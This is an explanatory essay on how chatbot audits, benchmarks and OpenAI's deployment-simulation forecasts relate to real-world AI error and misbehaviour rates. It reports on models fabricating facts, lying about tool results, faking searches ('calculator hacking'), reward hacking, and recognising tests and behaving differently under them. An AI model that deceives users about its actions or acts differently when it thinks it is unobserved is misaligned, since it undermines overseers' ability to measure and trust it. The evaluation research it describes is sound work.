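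Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical medical example. A hospital study tests 40 patients with a bacterial infection and 60 orthopaedic patients, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each, which give a precision of about 96%. A family doctor, whose patients have such infections 10% of the time, would use those figures to predict a precision of 78%. But a study in the general population finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which give a precision of 50%. The base rate therefore accounts for about 17 points of the fall, and the spectrum effect for the other 28.

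The remainder can be much smaller. For the economic news detector that Huang and colleagues tested, it was only about five points.

Suppose the publisher labels a random sample of 2,000 ordinary claims, of which 100 are false. The fact-checking model catches 75 of the false claims and wrongly flags 190 of the 1,900 true ones.

| | Archive | Predicted for ordinary claims | Measured on ordinary claims |
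|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Precision | 97.6% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 80.5% | 89.3% |

The base rate and both error rates differ between the archive and ordinary claims, but the effects of these differences on accuracy happen to cancel, so accuracy is almost the same on both. A publisher who compared only the two accuracy figures might wrongly conclude that the archive had been a good guide.

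Measured precision is nine points above the prediction, but this could be noise. The predicted precision could be anywhere from 14% to 28%, as calculated earlier, and the measured figure has a margin of error of about five points. The difference in sensitivity is much clearer. Sensitivity is between 88% and 92% for the archive's false claims, and between about 66% and 83% for ordinary ones.

The publisher should therefore compare the two error rates as well as precision. If the model caught only 45% of ordinary false claims and wrongly flagged 10% of true ones, its precision would still match the predicted 19.1%.

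## What do chatbot failure rates on known falsehoods say about everyday answers?

Most people use AI models to answer questions, not to judge claims. Auditors often test these answers by asking chatbots about stories that fact-checkers have already debunked. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and catalogues false claims, published one widely cited audit, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). It reported that ten leading chatbots repeated falsehoods from a Russian network 33% of the time. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* gave the figure as "a third of the time" but didn't mention that every prompt was about one of those falsehoods.

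The 33% figure is an estimate of the chance that a chatbot repeats a falsehood when the prompt is built on it. To find the chance that a user receives a falsehood in an everyday answer, one would multiply the failure rate for each kind of prompt by that kind's share of what people ask, then add the results.

An audit can measure a chatbot's failure rate on each kind of prompt. But auditors choose how many prompts of each kind to write, so the share of each kind in everyday use has to come from records of what people ask.

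The shares can matter a great deal, as figures from Blachez (2026), *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, illustrate. NewsGuard tested Le Chat on ten false claims about the war in Iran, with three prompts per claim. An "innocent" prompt asks neutrally about the claim, a "leading" prompt assumes it is true and asks for details, and a "malign" prompt asks for something like a news story that spreads it. The last column of the table uses invented shares.

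| Kind of prompt | Le Chat repeated the claim | Share in the audit | Share in a hypothetical stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent | 10% | 33.3% | 80% |
| Leading | 60% | 33.3% | 18% |
| Malign | 80% | 33.3% | 2% |
| Overall failure rate | | 50% | 20.4% |

The same 30 answers give a failure rate of 50% or 20%, depending on the weights. The 20% figure is very uncertain because it relies heavily on the ten innocent prompts. Le Chat failed on one of them, so its real failure rate on innocent prompts could plausibly be from about 2% to 40%.

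The malign prompts arguably don't belong in this calculation, because someone who asks for a fake news story knows it is fake. The people it might deceive are its later readers.

Even the 20% figure applies only when people ask about these stories. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 concerns one of them, and the chatbot gets 3% of all other prompts wrong. The chance of a false answer is then 0.001 × 20.4% + 0.999 × 3%, or about 3.02%. Known falsehoods contribute only 0.02 percentage points, so a chatbot that debunked every one of them would still give false answers almost as often in everyday use. A false story about a war may do more harm than a wrong date, but an evaluator would have to weight the harms separately to account for this.

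### Two audits of one Russian network

The Pravda network in NewsGuard's 2025 audit consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. NewsGuard had linked the network to 207 false claims and tested ten chatbots on 15 of them, using three prompts per claim. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 responses, debunked it in 48.22%, and gave no real answer in 18.22%.

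Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate of 5%. They wanted to know whether Russia was "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web with falsehoods, or whether chatbots cited Pravda only when reliable sources had not covered a topic. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern, using four instances of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 responses, 21 supported the false claim.

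| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 45, on 15 false claims | 13: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on obscure claims |
| Malign prompts | One third | No separate category |
| Chatbots | Ten | Four of the most widely used |
| Refusals | Reported separately | Counted as not supporting the claim |
| Repeated the falsehood | 33.55% | 5% |

Malign prompts could explain much of the gap. NewsGuard did not publish its 2025 results by kind of prompt, but if the ten chatbots had complied with 80% of the malign prompts, as Le Chat did a year later, their average failure rate on the other two kinds would have been about 10%.

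The failure rate also depends on which chatbots are tested. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 14 of the 21 failures that Alyukov and colleagues recorded, and the other three chatbots together failed on about 2% of their responses. NewsGuard's average included less popular products, such as You.com's assistant and Inflection's Pi, and gave them the same weight as ChatGPT. To estimate how often users encounter failures, an evaluator would have to weight each chatbot by how much people use it.

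The two teams also coded answers differently. NewsGuard counts a response as misinformation if it repeats the claim "authoritatively or only with a caveat urging caution". Alyukov and colleagues asked whether the chatbot had confirmed the claim. About ten of the responses they coded as not supporting disinformation presented Pravda's stories among conflicting reports. Counting those as failures would have raised their rate from 5% to about 7.5%.

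An older NewsGuard audit shows how much difference such rules can make. *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) reports 570 responses, of which 152 stated a falsehood outright, 29 repeated one with a disclaimer, 144 avoided the question and 245 debunked the claim. The failure rate is 27% if only outright falsehoods count, 32% if falsehoods with disclaimers also count, and 57% if avoiding the question counts as well. NewsGuard used the middle figure. The treatment of disclaimers changes the rate by only five points, so it probably explains little of the gap between the two Pravda audits.

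Timing may have helped the chatbots in the later test. NewsGuard published its report on 6 March 2025, and Alyukov and colleagues ran their prompts on 22 April. By then, a chatbot that searched the web could have found NewsGuard's explanation of why some of the claims were false. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* gives this as one reason replications produce different results. But Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models both before and after it had published debunkings of the claims.

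Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so their results can't show how much each contributed. The audits differed less in how often chatbots linked to Pravda articles, which happened in 12% of NewsGuard's responses and 9% of the responses that Alyukov and colleagues got to the five prompts they took from NewsGuard. This suggests that the chatbots found Pravda's material at roughly similar rates in both tests, and that the larger gap came from how they used it or how the auditors judged the responses.

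Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters and for not publishing all of them. NewsGuard replies that the leading and malign prompts are "a feature, not a bug", because some users arrive with an agenda and propagandists try to misuse chatbots. That is a good reason to test such prompts, but it does not justify giving each kind a third of the weight. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, since it cites a 35% failure rate among leading models when it promotes its own AI product.

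Alyukov and colleagues conclude that users are unlikely to encounter such content under normal conditions. They are probably right, but neither their 5% nor NewsGuard's 33.55% measures how often it appears in everyday use. Both figures come from prompts about known falsehoods, and neither team had data on how often people ask about them. Alyukov and colleagues call on AI companies to release that data.

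The 416 responses are weaker evidence than 416 independent answers would be, because they come from only 13 prompts, each given eight times to four chatbots. For three of the chatbots, two answers to the same prompt received different verdicts only 3–4% of the time. The failure rate therefore depends mostly on the choice of prompts, and a different 13 might have given a noticeably different rate.

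### NewsGuard's later audits

Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China false claims. The chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of responses in English and 33% in Mandarin. Comparing the 24% with the 33.55% from 2025 does not show that chatbots improved, because the newer headline figures leave out the malign prompts, and the claims and the list of chatbots had changed.

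The comparison between languages is more informative than either rate alone, because the chatbots faced the same ten claims in both. It is good evidence that they did worse on these particular falsehoods in Mandarin, which Lin and Blachez attribute to the large amount of Chinese state-sponsored content on Mandarin-language websites. The rate also varied by subject, from 20% for claims aimed at the West to 35% for claims aimed at Taiwan, so a different mix of the two would have changed the overall figure.

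NewsGuard also worked with the American broadcaster NPR to test six chatbots with innocent and leading questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. Google objected that such questions are "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. The objection is fair if someone reads the result as an everyday error rate, but NPR was testing what happens when a person looks up one of these stories. It found that the chatbots left the falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

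NPR counted muddled answers as failures. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta's chatbot wrongly presented the story as a French magazine's report. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so only someone who read that far would have come away with some doubt.

In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of chatbot answers about American elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers cited partisan websites that look like local newspapers. This figure measures how often the answers cited such sites, not how often they stated falsehoods, although the two are easy to confuse in a headline.

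NewsGuard's figures are harder to use as a record of progress. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. Among the prompts that chatbots answered, the rate rose from 26% to 35%. If refusals count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. Chatbots had become more willing to answer, and whether that made them worse depends on how bad a refusal is.

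The claims also changed between audits, because NewsGuard tests stories while they are spreading. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives failure rates of 40% for June 2025 and 25% for July by its broader measure, which includes refusals. The rate then rose to 35% in August. Chatbots probably did not improve and then deteriorate that quickly, and the July stories may have been easier to debunk. Repeating the same claims every month would avoid this problem, but those claims would become easier as debunkings accumulated online.

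### Questions chosen because models got them wrong

Other factuality tests start from a model's mistakes rather than a catalogue of false stories. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA in 2021 from questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. They tested their questions on GPT-3 and discarded most of those it consistently got right, which left 437. Without further testing, they then added 380 questions that they expected to mislead people and models.

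OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 and describes it as four thousand fact-seeking questions with short answers. Its writers looked for questions with a single, indisputable answer, and most questions had to draw a wrong answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. This is selection on the outcome, so those two models were bound to score badly.

GPT-4o answered about 38% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and got nearly all the rest wrong. But when OpenAI tested it on real ChatGPT conversations, about 13% of its factual claims were incorrect. The error rate was lower in the second test partly because GPT-4o could search the web, and partly because people seldom ask a chatbot for the sort of obscure fact that SimpleQA's writers sought.

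A fixed set of hard questions is still useful for tracking change. If a new model answers twice as many of the same questions correctly under the same conditions, it has improved on them. Even small revisions to the questions complicate such comparisons. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to an Anthropic system card, reports a score of 70.2% for Claude Mythos Preview on SimpleQA Verified, a Google benchmark derived from SimpleQA. GPT-4o scored 38% on the original, but some of the difference could come from the changes to the questions.

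### Error rates on users' own prompts

Developers can get closer to everyday use by checking answers to prompts that real users wrote. The earlier figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart published with GPT-5. The later ones come from GPT-5.2's system card, as reported by the news site Aigazine. OpenAI has since released several newer models.

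| Model | Test | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 chart | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | GPT-5 chart | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 (main) | GPT-5 chart | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 chart | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.2 card | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 card | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 card | 0.8% | 5.8% |

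The two results for GPT-5 Thinking show that error rates depend on the test, even when the prompts are realistic. In the later test, the model's share of wrong claims was a quarter as high as in the earlier one, but its share of answers with a major error was one and a half times as high. The prompts, the grading or the model's settings must have changed, so error rates are comparable only between models in the same test.

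The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. In the earlier test, GPT-5 Thinking made about 7.2 correct claims per answer, and 4.5% of its claims were wrong. A developer could truthfully advertise the model as more than 95% accurate, even though users would meet roughly one wrong claim for every three answers they read. Only one answer in 21 contained a major error.

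Another AI model with web access graded GPT-5.2's test. When errors are this rare, a few false alarms could account for much of the reported 0.8%, so the figure is rough.

*GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's newer system card for versions released in August, does not give an everyday error rate. OpenAI tested the models on typical conversations that involve many facts, on user-flagged mistakes, as in its GPT-5.5 tests, and on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. An AI model with web access again graded the answers. OpenAI warns that the results "do not reflect production prevalence" because it chose prompts to show where the model is most likely to go wrong.

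The results do show how error rates changed between models on the same prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The flagged conversations could have exaggerated the improvement, because OpenAI chose them for earlier models' failures. But the reduction was about as large on the typical fact-heavy conversations, which users had not flagged. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced errors by roughly 30% on both of those sets. So selection for past failures is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

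A study of American voters' questions suggests that failure rates on known falsehoods are not a safe upper limit on everyday error, even though auditors set out to find hard cases. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that researchers asked seven chatbots real questions about how to vote, and 13.9% of the answers in October were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

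That 13.9% is nearly three times the rate at which the older chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested supported Kremlin falsehoods, even though the voters' questions were not built around false stories. Registration deadlines vary by state and change over time, and there may be no fact check to correct a chatbot that gets one wrong. A chatbot can therefore be good at rejecting famous falsehoods and still be unreliable on routine questions.

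## How well do tests built from difficult prompts forecast behaviour after release?

A set of difficult prompts exaggerates how often a model fails, but it might still show whether a new model will fail more or less often than the last one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by comparing two sets of forecasts with the rates they measured after release. One set came from Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI builds from conversations its earlier models handled badly. The other came from deployment simulation, which replays a random sample of real conversations with the new model. Simulation predicted the direction of large changes much better than Challenging Prompts did, but its overall rate estimates were no better than assuming no change.

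### How deployment simulation works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers draw a uniform random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the instructions for the AI model that grades each category, and record the share of replies it flags. This share is the forecast.
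5. After release, the same graders label replies from real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and the other nine included inventing facts and lying about what a tool had returned. GPT-5 Thinking did all the grading and judged only the last reply in each conversation.

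The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the most convincing test because the team finalized them before looking at the outcomes. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

Challenging Prompts give a forecast of direction directly. If the new model fails on more of them than the old one did, the forecast is that failures will rise. To forecast a rate, the team fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models:

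log(rate in real conversations) = α × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

This is a weak basis for a forecast because it uses only three points to estimate two numbers. The set also covers only nine of the 20 categories, all of them disallowed content.

### Predicting whether failures will rise or fall

Three releases and nine categories give 27 changes to predict.

| Size of the actual change | Number | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
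|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

Neither method did much better than chance on the smaller changes, many of which may be noise. The methods differed on five of the 13 larger changes, and simulation was right on all five.

Three of those five cases concern extremism. No model failed on any of the Challenging Prompts in that category, so the set predicted no change, and Williams and colleagues counted this as wrong. That seems fair, because a developer relying on the set would have had no warning when the rate in real conversations rose more than fivefold with GPT-5.4. Without extremism, simulation would score nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven. Only four of the 13 large changes come from the GPT-5.4 forecasts. The evidence favours simulation, but less decisively than the scores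 of 92% and 54% suggest.

Even when Challenging Prompts correctly predicted the direction of a change, they could overstate its size. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on prompts about sexual content involving minors fell from 8.7% to 0.9%. In real conversations, it fell only from 9.4 to 7.2 per 100,000 replies. Selection on the outcome may be part of the reason, since a new model tends to look better on prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them.

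A group of similar prompts can also make a test result misleading. On the hate prompts, the share of acceptable replies fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations.

### Predicting how often failures will happen

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

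| Category | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Challenging Prompts forecast | Simulation forecast | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | none | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | none | 198.2 | 206.8 |
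| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | none | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The raw failure rates on Challenging Prompts are even further from real rates than these fitted forecasts are. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the prompts about graphic violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content, but in real conversations disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violence. The rate on Challenging Prompts was about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence, so no single factor can convert test rates into real ones.

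OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes another test, for which OpenAI does use a single factor. The test has more than 600 prompts and checks whether a model's answers reflect gender stereotypes. OpenAI chose the prompts to be about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, and divides the result by ten to estimate bias in typical use. Since the factor for Challenging Prompts differs twentyfold between two categories, a factor of ten would need checking against real conversations.

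Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of failures they later observed. If graders flag K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is:

loss = −[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

Simulation had a lower, and therefore better, loss than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. It also did better on average, with a one-sided p-value of 0.0469, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the methods were equally good. The non-violent wrongdoing category contributed a lot to this advantage. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the Challenging Prompts in that category, so the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, when the real rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

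The p-value should not carry much weight, because the team revised the analysis twice.

| Version | Against Challenging Prompts | Against no change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March forecasts, made before release | Better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.135) | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.642) |
| 20 April forecasts, made after release but before seeing outcomes | Better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) | Better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.199) |
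| Final analysis, corrected after seeing outcomes | Better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.0469) | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.6567) |

The April forecasts came from a more realistic simulation. The final version corrects two mistakes, one in the Challenging Prompts forecasts and one in a GPT-5.2 rate, and both corrections made simulation look worse. Williams and colleagues published all three versions and say the final comparison with Challenging Prompts is not confirmatory. The only forecasts made entirely before release did not beat Challenging Prompts by a statistically significant margin.

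Simulation did not, in any version, significantly outperform the assumption that each rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. In the final comparison, which depends on a few categories, simulation did better on lying about tools and worse by about the same amount on fabricated facts. Most of its remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

Two of the headline accuracy figures are less impressive when compared with the simple baseline of using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the baseline. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. OpenAI's *Predicting model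 behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the study's announcement, reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The baseline's median error for GPT-5.4 was also a factor of about 1.5.

OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories in which rates changed at least 1.5-fold. Simulation was closer than the old rate in eight of them, but this selection puts the old rate at a disadvantage because it must be wrong by at least 1.5-fold in every one. In the nine more stable categories, which cannot be identified before release, simulation was closer in only three.

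A developer would have to decide whether to believe a forecast of a large change. Five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were more than double or less than half GPT-5.2's actual rate, and in three of those cases the rate moved in the predicted direction. The best forecast was for lying about tools, which was predicted to rise threefold and did. The worst was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Simulation suggested that this would almost disappear, but the actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

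Simulation can also reveal new kinds of failure, an advantage these scores don't measure. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and no existing test set was designed to detect it. The team's automated audit found it in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance. This is only one example, and the behaviour is fairly common, but a test set built from past failures would have been unlikely to reveal it.

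### Did the errors come from the prompts or the replay?

A forecast can be wrong because people send the new model different prompts, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is then the product of two parts:

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / replay on GPT-5.4's prompts) × (replay on GPT-5.4's prompts / forecast)

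The first part measures the replay error, because the model and the prompts are the same on both sides. The second measures the effect of using GPT-5.2's older prompts instead. If the replay halves a rate and the older prompts double it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right by luck.

Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was generating the replies with different software from ChatGPT's own, a problem it has since fixed. When OpenAI later replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2.

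This finding supports using recent traffic to stand in for future traffic, because it comes from comparing prompts that users sent to the same product a few months apart. It doesn't support using an archive of failures. Challenging Prompts differ from ordinary traffic far more than those two sets differed from each other, and GPT-5.4's failure rate for harassment was 21% on Challenging Prompts and 0.06% on ordinary traffic.

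In recent traffic, rates for the typical category changed more during one model's time in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods. The team had sampled conversations from a long period to get a broad mix, and now thinks the most recent ones might have worked better.

### Whose conversations, and whose verdicts?

The samples used for both the forecasts and the "actual" rates left out business accounts, OpenAI employees, the coding product Codex, software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files. They also left out Temporary Chats and anyone who had not let OpenAI use their data. People may choose those privacy options when they want to discuss something sensitive, so misbehaviour rates could differ in those conversations.

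The same AI graders labelled both the simulated and the real replies, so their mistakes can raise both rates equally and leave the forecast looking accurate. Even one false alarm per 10,000 acceptable replies would account for most of the 11.4 flags per 100,000 recorded for non-violent wrongdoing. OpenAI suspected a similar problem with GPT-5.5, where removing personal details from conversations may have caused false alarms for fabricated facts.

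The replay also stops after the new model's first reply. The older model wrote all the earlier replies, and the user never responds to the new one. A single reply might not reveal, for example, that a new model gradually encourages a user's delusions. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

All of this evidence comes from one developer, and outsiders cannot check it because the conversations are private. OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but its next release did not provide a reliable second test. OpenAI changed its simulation so much after GPT-5.5 that it could not fairly compare that model's forecasts with what happened. Such changes can greatly alter a forecast. The harassment forecast fell from 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet OpenAI found no significant difference between the two models in that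 category when it simulated both the same way.

OpenAI now compares one simulation with another, which removes errors that affect both models equally. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this comparison predicted a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 40% in bad responses about mental health. OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing several categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

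### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators could use the same method if they had a suitable set of conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection whose creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their chats. They randomly sampled 100,000 conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each.

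Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, errors of that size would mean a forecast of about 4 or 24 from WildChat, and about 6 or 18 from the recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for an evaluator with no access to private data, but too weak to settle a close comparison.

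Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which can show whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Nearly all of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The errors were much larger for six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through a long task, and WildChat contains little of either. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

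Evaluators can also use public conversations to test different companies' models on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

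The best evidence here in favour of artificial tests is that one built to provoke failures ranked models almost exactly as ordinary conversations did. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. A model's everyday behaviour might reflect how it would act when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores might mostly reflect everyday faults such as overconfidence. In the second case, the agreement would be little reassurance about serious misbehaviour. The judge may also favour OpenAI's models, and nobody has compared WildChat forecasts for the other companies' models with their real failure rates.

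### How OpenAI describes its test sets

Evaluators can turn WildChat into a set of difficult prompts by selecting particular conversations from it. For one test in its *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI took the 200 WildChat conversations in each category whose last user message scored highest on its automatic moderation system. For its 2026 study, it drew 100,000 conversations at random.

OpenAI has also become clearer about what its tests represent. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI described its Production Benchmarks as "representative of production data", so a reader could reasonably have taken the scores as estimates of how often the model fails in everyday use. By the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI was calling them "representative of challenging examples from production data" and warning that their error rates did not represent average traffic.

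The GPT-6 Astra card includes similar warnings about tests of safety for teenagers and of dishonesty in coding. OpenAI says it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse than Astra on a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), because the prompts came from attacks aimed at earlier models. To check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model not used in training.

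### When a model recognises a test

Unusual prompts can also change how a model behaves, because it may detect that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in two main ways. They showed a finished conversation to a separate copy of the model and asked whether the conversation was real or a test. They also had a monitor read the original model's private reasoning for signs of "metagaming", which means thinking about how someone might grade or oversee its work.

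| Conversations | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to score well) | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench (software tasks) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (a mathematics contest) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious clues in the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". In the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The AIME result shows that a model can recognise a test when asked, even if it thinks little about being tested while answering.

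Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of cases when it thinks a situation is real and 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 99% of test cases and 5% of real ones, its failure rate will be about 1.0% in the test and 3.9% in use. The test would underestimate the failure rate almost fourfold, even if its tasks were otherwise typical. Knowing how common each kind of task is would not correct this, because the model behaves differently on the same task depending on whether it suspects a test.

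The error could also go the other way. OpenAI notes that a model may be careless because it wrongly believes it is in a toy environment. In the tests for scheming and reward hacking, AI monitors judged that metagaming had often influenced the model's decisions. But the monitors based this on the model's reasoning, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only whether the model suspected a test.

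These results don't count against Challenging Prompts, which come from real conversations and were not part of the comparison. OpenAI says that many of its own tests avoid the problem because they also come from real conversations. Selecting difficult conversations from real traffic mainly distorts the apparent failure rate, while inventing them can also distort the model's behaviour.

Realism is harder to achieve for agents, which read files, run commands and use online services. Letting an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another AI model make up the tools' responses. A judge then compared a real and a simulated ending to the same task and tried to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once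 the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

Newer models may be harder to fool. OpenAI used this method to replay 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company before releasing GPT-6 Astra, and the judge chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The gap was about as large when OpenAI left out every task in which either model voiced suspicion, so voiced suspicion probably doesn't explain Astra's better result, though a model could suspect a test without mentioning it.

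A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* wrote that tool errors and unexpected file changes can make a model suspicious in real use as well as in simulation. Purpose-built tests seem to arouse far more suspicion. According to OpenAI, the evaluation company Apollo Research found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples from Apollo's test environments, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

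## What can a clean red-team result prove about rare harms?

When a red team finds no failures, the result puts an upper bound on the model's failure rate for prompts like the ones the team tried. This can be strong evidence about common harms but is weak evidence about rare ones. The result applies to other people's prompts only if there is some reason to think the model handles them the same way.

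### From zero failures to an upper limit

Suppose a model fails on a share p of some population of prompts, and a tester draws n of them independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. If the tester sees none, any p that makes this chance less than 5% is implausible, so the 95% upper limit is the p that solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

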